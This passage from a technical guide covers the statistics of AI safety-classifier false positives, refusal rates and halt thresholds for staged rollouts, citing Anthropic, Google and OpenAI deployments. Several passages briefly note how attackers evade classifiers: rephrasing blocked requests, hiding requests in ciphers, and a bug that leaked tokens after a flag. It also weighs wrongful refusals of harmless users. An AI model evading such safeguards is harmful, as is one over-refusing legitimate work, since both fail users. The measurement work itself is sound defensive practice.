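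The table shows that a public test set predicts real use only roughly. At their chosen thresholds, the first two systems each refused 0.1% of WildChat. In production, both refused less than 0.1% of traffic, but one refused almost twice as much as the other.

### What 5,000 conversations can show

An increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues drew a separate 95% interval around each system's refusal rate, using the normal approximation. Comparing two such intervals treats the rates as if they came from two different sets of conversations. Whether 19 extra refusals stand out then depends on how many conversations the model refused without classifiers. These calculations use several assumed rates:

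| Refusal rate without classifiers | p-value for an increase of 0.38 points | Increase that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.6 points |
| 2% | 0.19 | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 0.39 | 1.3 points |

The increase is not significant at the usual 5% level if the model already refused more than about 0.8% of conversations. But if it already refused 2%, an unpaired test of this size would miss a true increase of 0.38 points about three quarters of the time, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence against an increase of that size.

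Both systems faced the same 5,000 conversations, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. Suppose all 19 are added refusals, meaning the classifiers blocked 19 conversations that the model would have answered, and the reverse never happened. McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations where the two systems differ, then gives a p-value of about 0.000004.

That assumption is plausible because a classifier placed on top of a model can block an answer but can't make the model answer something it refused. In their test on chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues generated the model's answers once, ran the classifiers on them, and counted the blocks that came on top of the model's own refusals. If they did the same with the 5,000 conversations, one added refusal is enough to show an increase without a significance test. An increase of 19 in 5,000 has a 95% interval of 0.23% to 0.59%,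 or between 2,300 and 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations.

Generating new answers for the guarded system would weaken the evidence, because models sometimes refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. If 52 conversations had changed from an answer to a refusal and 33 had changed from a refusal to an answer, the net increase in refusals would still be 19, but the p-value would be about 0.05.

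In both cases, "not significant" means only that the test could not distinguish the increase from chance, and here the test ignored the pairing, the most informative feature of the data. The best estimate is still an increase of 0.38 points. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a system that cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are not like for like

Anthropic's 2026 announcement describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which matches a fall from 0.38 to 0.05. But the two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is a percentage-point increase over the model's own refusals, so it excludes conversations that both the model and the classifiers would have refused. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including those the model would have refused anyway.

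The two figures may also use different units, since the earlier one is a share of conversations and the later one a share of queries. If a conversation counted as refused when any exchange was blocked, conversations averaged five exchanges, and flags were independent, 0.38% of conversations would correspond to about 0.08% of exchanges.

Almost everything else changed between the two tests. The earlier system screened for content about chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the later one also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The samples were taken nearly a year or more apart, and the later one was from December, when fewer students and laboratory workers may ask about chemistry.

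The 0.073% for the last-generation design is a fairer comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design and measured both systems in the same unit. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about 32%. The gap between 0.38% and 0.073% is too large to be sampling error, since the interval for 0.38% starts at 0.23%. Much of that gap probably comes from the thresholds. In 2025, the limits allowed the classifiers to add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, whereas the rebuilt version refused 0.1% of WildChat.

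Other writers have repeated the 0.38% as a plain false-positive rate. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* converts it to roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries wrongly flagged. The classifier's actual FPR may have been close to that, but nobody had established that all 19 conversations were harmless, and the interval alone runs from about 1 in 440 to 1 in 170.

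### Estimating the FPR from reviewed flags

A developer can get an FPR from unlabelled traffic without labelling most of it. Every false positive is a flagged item, so reviewers need only look at the flags. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 1,000,000 exchanges in a shadow deployment. Reviewers label 100 of the 500, chosen at random, and judge 80 to be harmless. The calculation is:

1. The estimated number of false positives is 500 × 80/100 = 400.
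2. The number of harmless exchanges is 1,000,000 minus the harmful ones. If harm is rare, this is almost exactly 1,000,000.
3. The FPR is about 400/1,000,000, or 0.04%.

The second step barely changes the FPR. Even if 1% of the traffic were harmful, the denominator would be 990,000 and the FPR would still round to 0.04%.

There are two sources of sampling error. The 95% interval for the share of harmless flags, 80 out of 100, is about 71% to 87%. The number of flags would also vary from one million exchanges to the next, typically by about 22. Taking both into account, and assuming independent flags, the interval for the FPR is roughly 0.035% to 0.045%. Reviewing more flags removes only the first source of error:

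| Flags reviewed, 80% harmless | Approximate 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.031% to 0.049% |
| 50 | 0.034% to 0.047% |
| 100 | 0.035% to 0.045% |
| 200 | 0.036% to 0.045% |
| All 500 | 0.036% to 0.044% |

Reviewing 100 flags therefore gives nearly as good an estimate of the overall rate as reviewing all of them. A developer may still want to read the rest, because a sample of 100 could miss a fault that affects one small group of users.

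Clustering affects the uncertainty more than the number of reviews does. If the 500 flags came from 50 users with ten flags each, the uncertainty in the count alone would rise from about ±9% to about ±28%. Reviewers should also sample from the whole period, because the first 100 flags may all come from the first week or from one heavy user.

A developer who only wants to show that the FPR is below a limit may not need to review any flags. When harm is rare, the FPR can't be much higher than the flag rate, since at worst every flag is wrong. With 500 independent flags in a million exchanges, the 95% upper bound on the flag rate is about 0.054%, so the developer can already claim an FPR below 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues don't describe any review of flags, but their 0.05% figure is an approximate upper bound on the FPR for that month's traffic.

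Treating the flag rate as an estimate of the FPR, rather than a ceiling, is riskier in fields where harmful and harmless requests look alike. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless test data included user traffic with personal details removed, and they kept a set of random long prompts for the final test. Such data is valuable because the probes had learned mainly from short prompts, since training on long ones was expensive, and one established type of probe flagged too many harmless long prompts. But requests for help defending a network closely resemble requests for help attacking one, so someone has to read the flagged requests to know which flags are errors.

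Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action without asking the user. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the full system had a reported FPR of 0.4%, or about 40 blocked actions. If ten of those 40 had been dangerous, the FPR would be about 0.3%. The 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% also doesn't account for the fact that employees of an AI company are an unusual group of programmers.

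If the review leads to a change in the classifier, the count has to start again, because the old flags came from the previous version. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports that its monitor's false alarm was fixed before the official shadow period began, so all 26 days without an alarm describe the repaired version. If days are independent, 26 clean days give an upper bound of about 11% on the chance of an alarm per day, so an alarm every ten days or so would still be possible.

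### How reviewer error changes the estimate

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Let a be the share of harmless flags that they wrongly call harmful, and b the share of harmful flags that they wrongly call harmless. If q is the true share of flags that are harmless, the share that the reviewers call harmless is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

Solving for q gives

q = (observed share − b) / (1 − a − b).

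With 500 flags in a million exchanges and an observed share of 80%, the estimates are:

| Harmless flags called harmful (a) | Harmful flags called harmless (b) | Corrected FPR | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.040% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.044% | 11% |
| 0% | 10% | 0.039% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.044% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.050% | 0% |

The FPR changes little because it can't exceed the flag rate. Precision is much more sensitive. In the last row, the classifier has caught nothing, and all 20 apparent true positives are reviewers' mistakes. Labelling error also affects the FPR estimate far less than it would on a fully labelled test set.

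Reviewers who know that the classifier flagged an item may justify a mistaken flag, so a developer can mix in unflagged exchanges and hide the classifier's decisions. Adding items with known answers also gives rough estimates of a and b. If reviewers wrongly call 5 of 50 known harmless items harmful, the 95% interval for a is about 3% to 22%. With b at zero, the corrected FPR could then be anywhere from 0.041% to 0.050%, before allowing for sampling error in the flags. The known items have to be about as difficult as real flags, or the estimates will be too optimistic.

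Some disagreements come from the definition of harm. Sharma and colleagues instructed their input classifier to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the content, because attackers use ciphers to hide requests. Flagging a child's conversation about inventing a secret alphabet would be a correct detection under that rule but a false positive by any ordinary standard. The developer needs to settle such cases in writing before the review. The child's conversation should count as a false positive if the developer is measuring how often the system gets in the way of harmless users.

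### Why reviewed flags cannot give recall

In the same example, the reviewers judged 20 of 100 flagged exchanges to be harmful, which suggests that the classifier caught about 100 harmful exchanges in total. To calculate recall, the developer also needs the number it missed, and those are among the 999,500 exchanges that nobody reviewed. The flags would look the same whether the classifier missed five harmful exchanges, for a recall of 95%, or 900, for a recall of 10%.

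Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic is a very inefficient way to estimate how many harmful exchanges the classifier missed. Suppose it caught 100 and missed 100 among about a million unflagged exchanges, for a recall of 50%. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain one missed exchange on average, and none about 37% of the time. If reviewers found none, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, or about 300 missed exchanges in total. The developer could then claim only that recall was at least about 25%, treating the count of 100 detections as exact. Reviewers who wrongly called even 0.1% of harmless exchanges harmful would also produce about ten false discoveries.

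With a two-stage system, reviewers can sample the exchanges that the first stage escalated and the second stage cleared. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it, leaving about 54,500 such exchanges per million. Harmful exchanges are probably more common among these than in the rest of the traffic. But a sample of them reveals only the second stage's mistakes, because an attack disguised well enough to get a low score from the probe would never reach the second stage.

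Measuring recall requires a separate set of harmful examples. Anthropic tested the coding agent's classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. An employee had refused each action or someone had identified it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

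### What changes once the classifier blocks

Once the classifier acts, some users will rephrase a blocked request and try again, and the classifier may flag the new wording too. The coding agent also looks for another way after it receives the reason for a block, and the system stops it after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Suppose the classifier flags 0.4% of harmless actions in a silent run, and each blocked action leads to a retry with a 30% chance of another false positive. The live system would then produce about 0.57 false positives for every 100 actions the agent originally intended.

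A shadow deployment can also record more false positives than a live system would. A chemist may ask ten questions about the same compound and collect ten flags. On a live system she might give up after the first block, so the count would be one, even though her experience would be much worse.

When affected users leave, later measurements also look better. In the earlier example, the average FPR is 0.05% and every error falls on 1% of users. If half of those users leave, the FPR drops to about 0.025% without any change to the classifier. A team that watched only the rate would think the rollout was going well.

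There is little direct evidence about how often people do any of these things. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of conversations on emotionally and ethically sensitive subjects, found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops interacting. The study covers a chatbot's own refusals, so it doesn't show how often a chemistry student would react in these ways after a classifier blocked them by mistake. User reports become available only after launch (see "Evidence after release: Claude Fable 5 in 2026").

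During a shadow deployment, attackers get no sign that the classifier has flagged them, so they have no reason to change their wording. Once it starts blocking them, they can try variations until one works, and a classifier that caught most attacks in the shadow deployment may catch far fewer a month later. If the developer responds by lowering the decision threshold, the FPR measured in the shadow deployment no longer applies.

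A silent run also doesn't test the blocking mechanism. During Anthropic's first red-teaming contest, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow log would have recorded a success, because the classifier's decision was correct. A similar error could cut off an answer that the classifier had not flagged, and the log would show no false positive.

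## Setting the halt threshold for one rollout stage

Suppose a developer switches on a new classifier for a stage of 50 harmless requests and plans to halt the rollout if the FPR exceeds 1%. One false positive in 50 is 2%, so the rule halts the rollout at the first one. It would halt a classifier with a true FPR of 0.5%, half the limit, 22% of the time. A classifier with a true FPR of 2%, twice the limit, would pass 36% of the time. Halting at the second false positive instead would cut the false halts to 3%, but the worse classifier would then pass 74% of the time.

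The number of false positives needed to exceed the 1% limit also depends on the stage size. Two are enough on 100 requests, while 1,000 requests require 11. A usable halt threshold therefore consists of a stage size and a false-positive count, which the developer has to work out together. The error rates below come from the binomial distribution or its Poisson approximation and assume independent, correctly labelled requests unless stated otherwise.

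### Solving for the stage size and the trigger count

Manufacturers have the same problem when they inspect a sample of parts and must decide whether to send back the whole batch. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a statistics handbook, uses the example of accepting a batch if a sample of 52 parts contains at most three defective ones. This plan accepts 99.8% of batches in which 1% of the parts are defective, 74% of those with 5% and 11.5% of those with 12%. A graph of these acceptance rates is called an operating characteristic curve, and the method consists of choosing two points on it:

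1. Choose an acceptable FPR, at which halting would be a mistake.
2. Choose an unacceptable FPR, at which continuing would be a mistake.
3. Choose α, the largest tolerable chance of a false halt, and β, the largest tolerable chance of a missed halt.
4. Find the smallest stage size n, and the trigger count t, that keep both chances within those limits.

The rollout continues if the stage ends with fewer than t false positives. The probability of this is the binomial sum from "How many examples a claim about a classifier needs", with t − 1 allowed false positives and the true FPR in place of the limit. This probability must be at least 1 − α at the acceptable FPR and at most β at the unacceptable FPR. NIST notes that the two equations have no simple direct solution, but a short program can try values of t in turn until some stage size satisfies both.

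The two rates are decisions about the product, so it may help to express them in terms that users would recognise. With independent errors, an FPR of 0.1% interrupts about 2% of harmless 20-exchange sessions and an FPR of 0.3% interrupts about 6%. Suppose the developer decides that the first is acceptable and the second isn't. The table shows how several rules would perform:

| Harmless requests in the stage | Halt at this many false positives | False halts (true FPR 0.1%) | Missed halts (true FPR 0.3%) |
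|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 500 | 2 | 9% | 56% |
| 500 | 3 | 1% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 14% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 6 | 38% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 8 | 13% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 3% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 12 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 1% | 0.7% |

At 500 requests, no trigger count keeps both false halts and missed halts low, because the two classifiers would produce 0.5 and 1.5 false positives on average, which is too close to tell them apart. At 5,000 requests the averages are 5 and 15, and halting at the 10th false positive gives about 3% false halts and 7% missed halts.

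Ten false positives in 5,000 is a rate of 0.2%, between the two chosen rates. A developer who halted whenever the observed rate exceeded the acceptable 0.1% would halt at the sixth false positive and stop 38% of acceptable classifiers. If the developer halted only when the observed rate exceeded 0.3%, the halt would come at the 16th false positive, and a classifier with a true FPR of 0.3% would pass 57% of the time.

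*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspecting batches, gives 5% and 10% as the customary limits for wrongly rejecting a good batch and wrongly accepting a bad one. It recommends stricter limits where either mistake is expensive. With the customary limits and an acceptable FPR of 0.1%, the stage size depends heavily on the unacceptable rate:

| Unacceptable FPR | Harmless requests needed | Halt at |
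|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 530 | 3 |
| 0.5% | about 1,340 | 4 |
| 0.3% | about 3,950 | 8 |
| 0.2% | about 12,400 | 19 |

A product with little traffic may have to accept a wide gap between the two rates. If it receives 2,000 requests a day and the stage covers 5% of them, the classifier runs on 100 a day. Collecting 5,000 requests would take 50 days, but a stage of 530 would take less than a week and would still catch a classifier with an FPR of 1% about nine times in ten.

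On a large product, a small first stage is best used to catch obvious problems. Google recommends judging the smallest stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and leaving subtler measures to larger stages. For a classifier, a 500-request stage that halts at the third false positive would stop a rollout with a 2% FPR more than 99% of the time. The later stage of 5,000 requests can then test for the difference between 0.1% and 0.3%.

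Passing a stage is only weak evidence that a classifier's FPR is low. A classifier that finishes with nine false positives in 5,000 has a 95% upper bound of 0.31%, so the developer can't yet claim an FPR below 0.3%, let alone 0.1% (see "How many examples a claim about a classifier needs"). The rule also doesn't reliably halt or pass classifiers with FPRs between the two chosen rates. For example, it halts one with an FPR of 0.2% about 54% of the time.

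These middling classifiers can cause more false positives than the bad ones. The average FPR that users face after the check is the classifier's FPR multiplied by the chance of continuing, if a halted classifier counts as zero. This average is about 0.12% for a classifier with an FPR of 0.15%, but 0.02% for one with an FPR of 0.3%, because the rule usually stops the second. NIST finds the same pattern in its 52-part plan, where the average share of defective parts that gets past inspection is highest for batches with 6% defective. The developer can reduce these false positives by repeating the check at the next stage, with more traffic.

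### What to count

A trigger count has a practical advantage over a rate because the developer can watch it continuously. The number of false positives never falls, so if it reaches ten during the stage, it will be at least ten at the end. Halting at the tenth false positive therefore has the same error rates as waiting until the end of the stage. A classifier with an FPR of 2% would reach ten after about 500 requests on average. An observed rate goes up and down, so checking it repeatedly produces extra false halts (see "Checking the rate repeatedly while traffic arrives").

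The count should include only flags that reviewers have judged to be wrong. Reviewing flags takes little work, since 5,000 requests would produce about five false positives at the acceptable rate and 15 at the unacceptable one. Halting on unreviewed flags is faster, but it works only if harmful requests are very rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 95% of those, a classifier with an acceptable false-positive rate would produce nearly ten flags on average in 5,000 requests, so halting at the tenth flag would stop its rollout about half the time. A developer could instead pause at the tenth flag, have someone read all ten within the hour, and resume if most of them were correct.

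Repeated errors for the same person also weaken the rule. If every affected user produces five false positives, ten false positives come from only two users. Halting at ten false positives in 5,000 requests then gives 26% false halts and 20% missed halts, the same as halting at two in 1,000 independent requests. Counting affected users, and setting the threshold on that count, avoids treating one user's five errors as five separate pieces of evidence. The stage still needs many more users to bring the rates of false and missed halts back down.

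### A fixed limit or a comparison with a control group

A fixed trigger is reliable only while the traffic stays the same. During exam season, biology students may send many more borderline requests, and the FPR may rise without any change to the classifier. Comparing the stage with last week's figures has the same weakness. Google warns against before-and-after comparisons, such as comparing a weekday with a weekend, because time is one of the largest causes of change.

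Software teams usually compare the new version with a control group that runs the old version at the same time. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the new one, rather than using the existing production servers as the control. It also recommends giving both copies the same amount and type of traffic. For classifiers, matching the traffic matters most, so the developer should assign users to the two groups at random.

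Suppose each group has 5,000 harmless requests and the developer halts if the new classifier produces at least six more false positives than the old one. If both have an FPR of 0.1%, this rule causes a false halt 4% of the time. If the new one instead has an FPR of 0.3%, the rule fails to trigger a halt 16% of the time, compared with 7% for the fixed trigger of ten. The comparison is less sensitive because the old classifier's count also varies by chance.

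The control group is worth that drawback when traffic changes. If exam season doubles both classifiers' FPRs to 0.2%, the fixed trigger would halt the new classifier 54% of the time, even though it is no worse than the old one. The comparison with the control group would halt it about 11% of the time.

With a classifier, unlike most software, the developer has a third option of running the old version silently on the same requests that the new one acts on, as in the paired tests described earlier. If the new version repeats all of the old one's errors and adds others, halting at six added false positives would miss an FPR of 0.3% only 7% of the time. If the two versions flag exactly the same requests, the rule never halts the rollout. The developer still needs a separate control group to measure what users do after a block, such as rephrasing or leaving.

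If the control group has no classifier, the classifier's own log is a much clearer source than a comparison of total refusals. A main model that refuses 1% of harmless requests by itself would produce about 50 refusals in each group of 5,000. Chance would typically move the difference between the groups by about ten refusals, and a classifier with an FPR of 0.3% could add only 15.

A comparison also can't show that either version is good. Google's automated system for judging releases checks only whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the control (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*). If each new classifier had an FPR 20% higher than the one before, every release could pass, but after ten releases the FPR would be about six times as high. The Google system also learns to ignore failures that are typical of a service, so if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release,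 it eventually treats the danger as normal.

A developer should therefore use both triggers: a comparison to catch a version that is worse than its predecessor, and a fixed limit to catch gradual decline. Google recommends using absolute measures alongside the comparison because the new version and the control can deteriorate together. Halting when either trigger fires raises the chance of a false halt, so each trigger should fire at a slightly higher count than it would if used alone.

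### One total or separate triggers

A total false-positive count can hide a severe problem in one subject. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares a safety classifier built for Taiwan with existing ones on local prompts. One existing classifier, Qwen3Guard in its strict setting, flagged 21 of about 530 harmless prompts, and 18 of the 21 were on political topics. Many were general discussions of public figures, and one asked the model to write a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine as if it were Taiwan's president. From the total alone, a developer would know that the classifier had a problem, but not that it was unusable for political discussion and nearly faultless elsewhere.

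With a less extreme classifier, the total may not reach the trigger. Suppose 2% of requests concern virology, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. A stage of 5,000 harmless requests would produce between seven and eight false positives on average, so a halt at ten would let the rollout continue 78% of the time, even though virologists would face a hundred times the FPR of other users.

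The stage contains only 100 virology requests, but a separate trigger for virology can still catch an FPR as high as 5%. Halting at the third virology false positive would miss a 5% FPR about 12% of the time. At an acceptable FPR of 0.5%, the same trigger would halt the stage unnecessarily 1.4% of the time.

Adding many such triggers makes false halts more likely again. If 20 subjects each had 100 requests and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, at least one would reach three false positives about 25% of the time. Raising each trigger to four reduces this to about 3%, but then the developer would miss the 5% error rate in virology 26% of the time.

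Release tools differ in how they treat a single failed metric. Davidovič and Beyer describe a strict rule under which one failed check fails the whole evaluation. In Spinnaker, a group of metrics can pass even if one of them fails, so its documentation suggests marking the most important metrics as critical, so that any one of them fails the release immediately. Google advises ranking metrics by how well they reflect problems that users notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most.

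The developer of a safety classifier should name a few critical groups before the stage begins, starting with the subjects the classifier is meant to police. Google's guide to safeguards warns that safety classifiers can overreact to content about identities that are often targets of online abuse, so that content is another candidate. Groups that reviewers notice only after reading the flags are useful for finding faults, but a halt rule written at that point has no known error rate.

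### What replaces a halted classifier

In ordinary software, a false halt is a nuisance. Davidovič and Beyer say a failed evaluation usually pauses the rollout or restores the old version, which is much less disruptive than waking an engineer at 4 a.m. Halting a safety classifier can also remove protection, and how much depends on what takes over.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The new classifier has an FPR of 0.3% and a recall of 95%. The old one had 0.1% and 80%. A stronger second-stage classifier is also available, which would clear 90% of the new classifier's false positives and, by mistake, 2% of its correct detections. At full traffic, the daily results would be:

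| Choice | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new classifier | 3,000 | 5 |
| Return to the old version | 1,000 | 20 |
| Put the new classifier in shadow mode, with nothing else active | 0 | 100 |
| Add the second-stage check | 300 | 7 |

Returning to the old version prevents 2,000 wrongful refusals but lets through 15 more harmful requests, so it is better than keeping the new classifier if one harmful request does less damage than about 133 wrongful refusals. For shadow mode, the break-even figure is about 32 wrongful refusals. A second-stage check is the best choice in this example, although it uses computing time and the developer has to build it beforehand.

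Falling back to a less capable model doesn't change the number of false positives, but each one does less harm because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this arrangement for the company's coding tools, where requests that automated systems wrongly flag as dangerous security work may go to GPT-5.2. A developer with a good fallback can reasonably set a higher trigger count than one whose system refuses outright. The fallback also affects how harmful requests are handled, because the weaker model might answer some of them.

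If the false positives fall on one identifiable group, the developer can relax the classifier for that group and continue the rollout for everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme works roughly like this. Security specialists who pass its vetting get fewer refusals from the classifiers when they look for vulnerabilities in systems they are authorised to test. The programme doesn't help legitimate users who haven't applied or are still waiting for a decision.

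Delaying a rollout can also do harm. Suppose the new classifier's true FPR is 0.1%, no worse than the old one's, and a false halt delays it by a week. During that week, the old classifier would let through about 105 more harmful requests (15 a day) than the new one would have at full traffic. If the true FPR is instead 0.3% and the developer misses the halt, the new classifier might run at a 10% share of traffic for a week before the next check catches the problem. That would cause about 1,400 extra wrongful refusals. Whether α or β should be smaller depends on how the developer weighs the additional harmful requests against the additional wrongful refusals.

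### Tight and loose triggers

The argument for a tight trigger is that halting early does little harm. At a 1% share, few people lose protection, and the old version can take over within minutes. Each expansion multiplies the number of people affected by an undetected fault, and some of them will leave before anyone fixes it. Chu and colleagues, who work at a Taiwanese telecoms company, report from their own deployments that false positives can substantially worsen users' experience and increase maintenance costs.

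This argument is weak because most new versions are probably fine, so a tight trigger mostly halts good ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 new versions have an FPR of 0.3% and the other 95 have 0.1%. On 5,000 requests, halting at six false positives would stop about 41 versions, only five of them bad. Halting at ten would stop between seven and eight, more than half of them bad, and would miss about one bad version in every 300 releases. With the threshold at six, about seven out of eight halts would be unnecessary, and engineers who notice this will start overriding them, as happened with the health checks at Meta.

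The argument for a loose trigger is that the harm could be severe. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it withheld unrestricted access for high-risk cybersecurity work and delayed full automated access because it believed the model had crossed a new risk threshold. Someone who accepts that reasoning may also accept many wrongful refusals, as Anthropic did with its conservative tuning of Claude Fable 5 (see "Evidence after release: Claude Fable 5 in 2026"). In the example above, if letting through one harmful request were as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals, the new classifier's 15 extra detections a day would justify an FPR up to 15 percentage points higher than the old version's.

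That number depends on the doubtful assumption that every harmful request would otherwise lead to serious harm. If only one in 1,000 came from someone able and willing to use the answer, the justified increase would fall from 15 points to 0.015. A blocked attacker may also rephrase the request or use another company's model. In cybersecurity, the people wrongly refused are often defenders, so false positives can make systems less secure. OpenAI acknowledges that security professionals may be affected while it calibrates its classifiers.

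Severity is still a good reason to choose higher rates in the first two steps of the method. A developer who accepts an FPR of 1% but not 3% can run a stage of 500 requests and halt at ten false positives, with about the same error rates as the earlier rule for 5,000 requests. Even a very cautious developer needs some trigger, because a classifier that refuses 20% of harmless requests is probably broken and may not be catching attacks either.

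For most classifiers, a moderately tight halt threshold is best supported, with the old version ready to take over. A loose threshold is much easier to justify for a first classifier, because there is no earlier version to fall back on and halting it leaves the model unprotected. In that case, the developer could also halt the release of the model itself, which avoids the choice between refusing harmless users and answering dangerous requests.

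### Published rollout practice

Software companies publish a good deal about how they stop a release. Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's system evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a pass or fail rather than a p-value, so that each team doesn't have to invent its own rule for acting on one. GrowthBook, which sells software for experiments, shows a "Revert Now" button when an important metric gets worse, and a separate warning when users aren't divided between the groups as planned. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

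The numbers in these guides don't transfer well to false positives. Spinnaker suggests at least 50 data points per metric and a three-hour trial, with a score below 75 failing immediately and a final score of 95 needed to pass. Its data points are readings over time, so if a service handles ten harmless requests a minute, 50 one-minute readings cover 500 requests. The table above shows how little can be concluded from 500 requests. The scores also combine many metrics and don't indicate what FPR is acceptable.

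Guidance for AI systems tends to describe the order of the stages without giving a halt threshold. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends that automated workflows start by only reporting, then show what they would change, then make changes to a disposable copy if necessary, and finally change the live system. It gives no error count at which a workflow should go back a stage. It also recommends saving each prediction when the workflow makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs later. This is good advice for classifiers, because rerunning an old request on a newer version may produce a different score.

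No AI developer appears to have published the number or rate of false positives at which it would halt a classifier's rollout. The closest figures serve other purposes. Anthropic used limits such as 0.5 percentage points of added refusals on WildChat to choose decision thresholds for its 2025 classifiers before release. OpenAI's seven-day period applies to customers whose requests are repeatedly flagged, and in its cybersecurity documentation OpenAI says only that it expects "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected. According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the model's fallback, but that forecast included both correct triggers and false positives.

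On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of its coding agent Codex with new instructions for the automatic reviewer that checks the agent's actions, and four days later another release restored the old ones. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes the release note, which attributes the reversal to a "prompting regression" and gives no error count. Without a published halt threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the four days were a planned stage that ended in a halt or the time it took for complaints to accumulate.

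## Checking the rate repeatedly while traffic arrives

Suppose a developer watches the running FPR on a dashboard and plans to halt the rollout if it reaches 0.2%. If the developer looks only once, after 5,000 harmless requests, this rule halts a classifier with an acceptable FPR of 0.1% about 3% of the time. If the developer applies it after every request, it halts the same classifier about 50% of the time. A single false positive among the first 500 requests puts the running rate at 0.2% or higher, and that alone happens 39% of the time. (Figures in this section without a source are calculations that assume independent, correctly labelled requests.)

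Significance tests fail in the same way. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer looks once, and every further look raises that chance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that, for normally distributed data, five equally spaced looks at the 5% level give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and ten looks give about 19%. The chance grows more slowly than the number of looks because each look reuses the earlier data, but it keeps growing. In an example from Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, testing after every observation gives 26.1%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that someone who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually get one, even if there is no real effect.

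A fixed trigger count needs no correction for repeated checks, since the total number of false positives never falls (see "Setting the halt threshold for one rollout stage"). But a developer who plans to halt at the tenth false positive must wait for all ten, even if five arrive in the first few hundred requests. Sequential tests allow an earlier halt while keeping the total chance of a false halt within a chosen limit.

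### Limits for a few planned checks

Group-sequential tests come from clinical trials, where a committee examines the results at a few planned points. The simplest correction is to use a stricter level at every look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at a level of 1.07% each keep the total at 5%. Stuart Pocock recommended constant levels of this kind in 1977. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed levels that start out extremely strict and end close to 5%. For five equally spaced looks and a two-sided total of 5%, the levels are:

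| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The O'Brien-Fleming levels suit a trial whose organisers want to stop early only for overwhelming evidence and to lose little power in the final analysis. In a rollout, halting early spares more users, so levels closer to Pocock's are usually better.

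Both designs assume a fixed number of evenly spaced checks, but alpha spending is more flexible. The developer decides in advance how quickly to use up the total allowance for false halts, and each check may use whatever has become available by then. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes the usual arrangement, in which the share of the allowance spent depends on the share of the total information that has arrived. If traffic is slow one day, that day's check gets a smaller share. The developer still can't add a check in response to a worrying count, since the timing would then depend on the results.

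When false positives are rare, counts are easier to work with than significance levels. Suppose a stage has 5,000 harmless requests, with a check after every 1,000, and the allowance for false halts grows by one percentage point per check. The second column shows the lowest trigger counts that stay within the allowance. The last column shows the single trigger of ten from the previous section.

| Harmless requests so far | Halt at | False halts so far (true FPR 0.1%) | Bad classifiers halted so far (true FPR 0.3%) | Bad classifiers halted so far with a single trigger of 10 |
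|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.4% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 1.8% | 56% | 8% |
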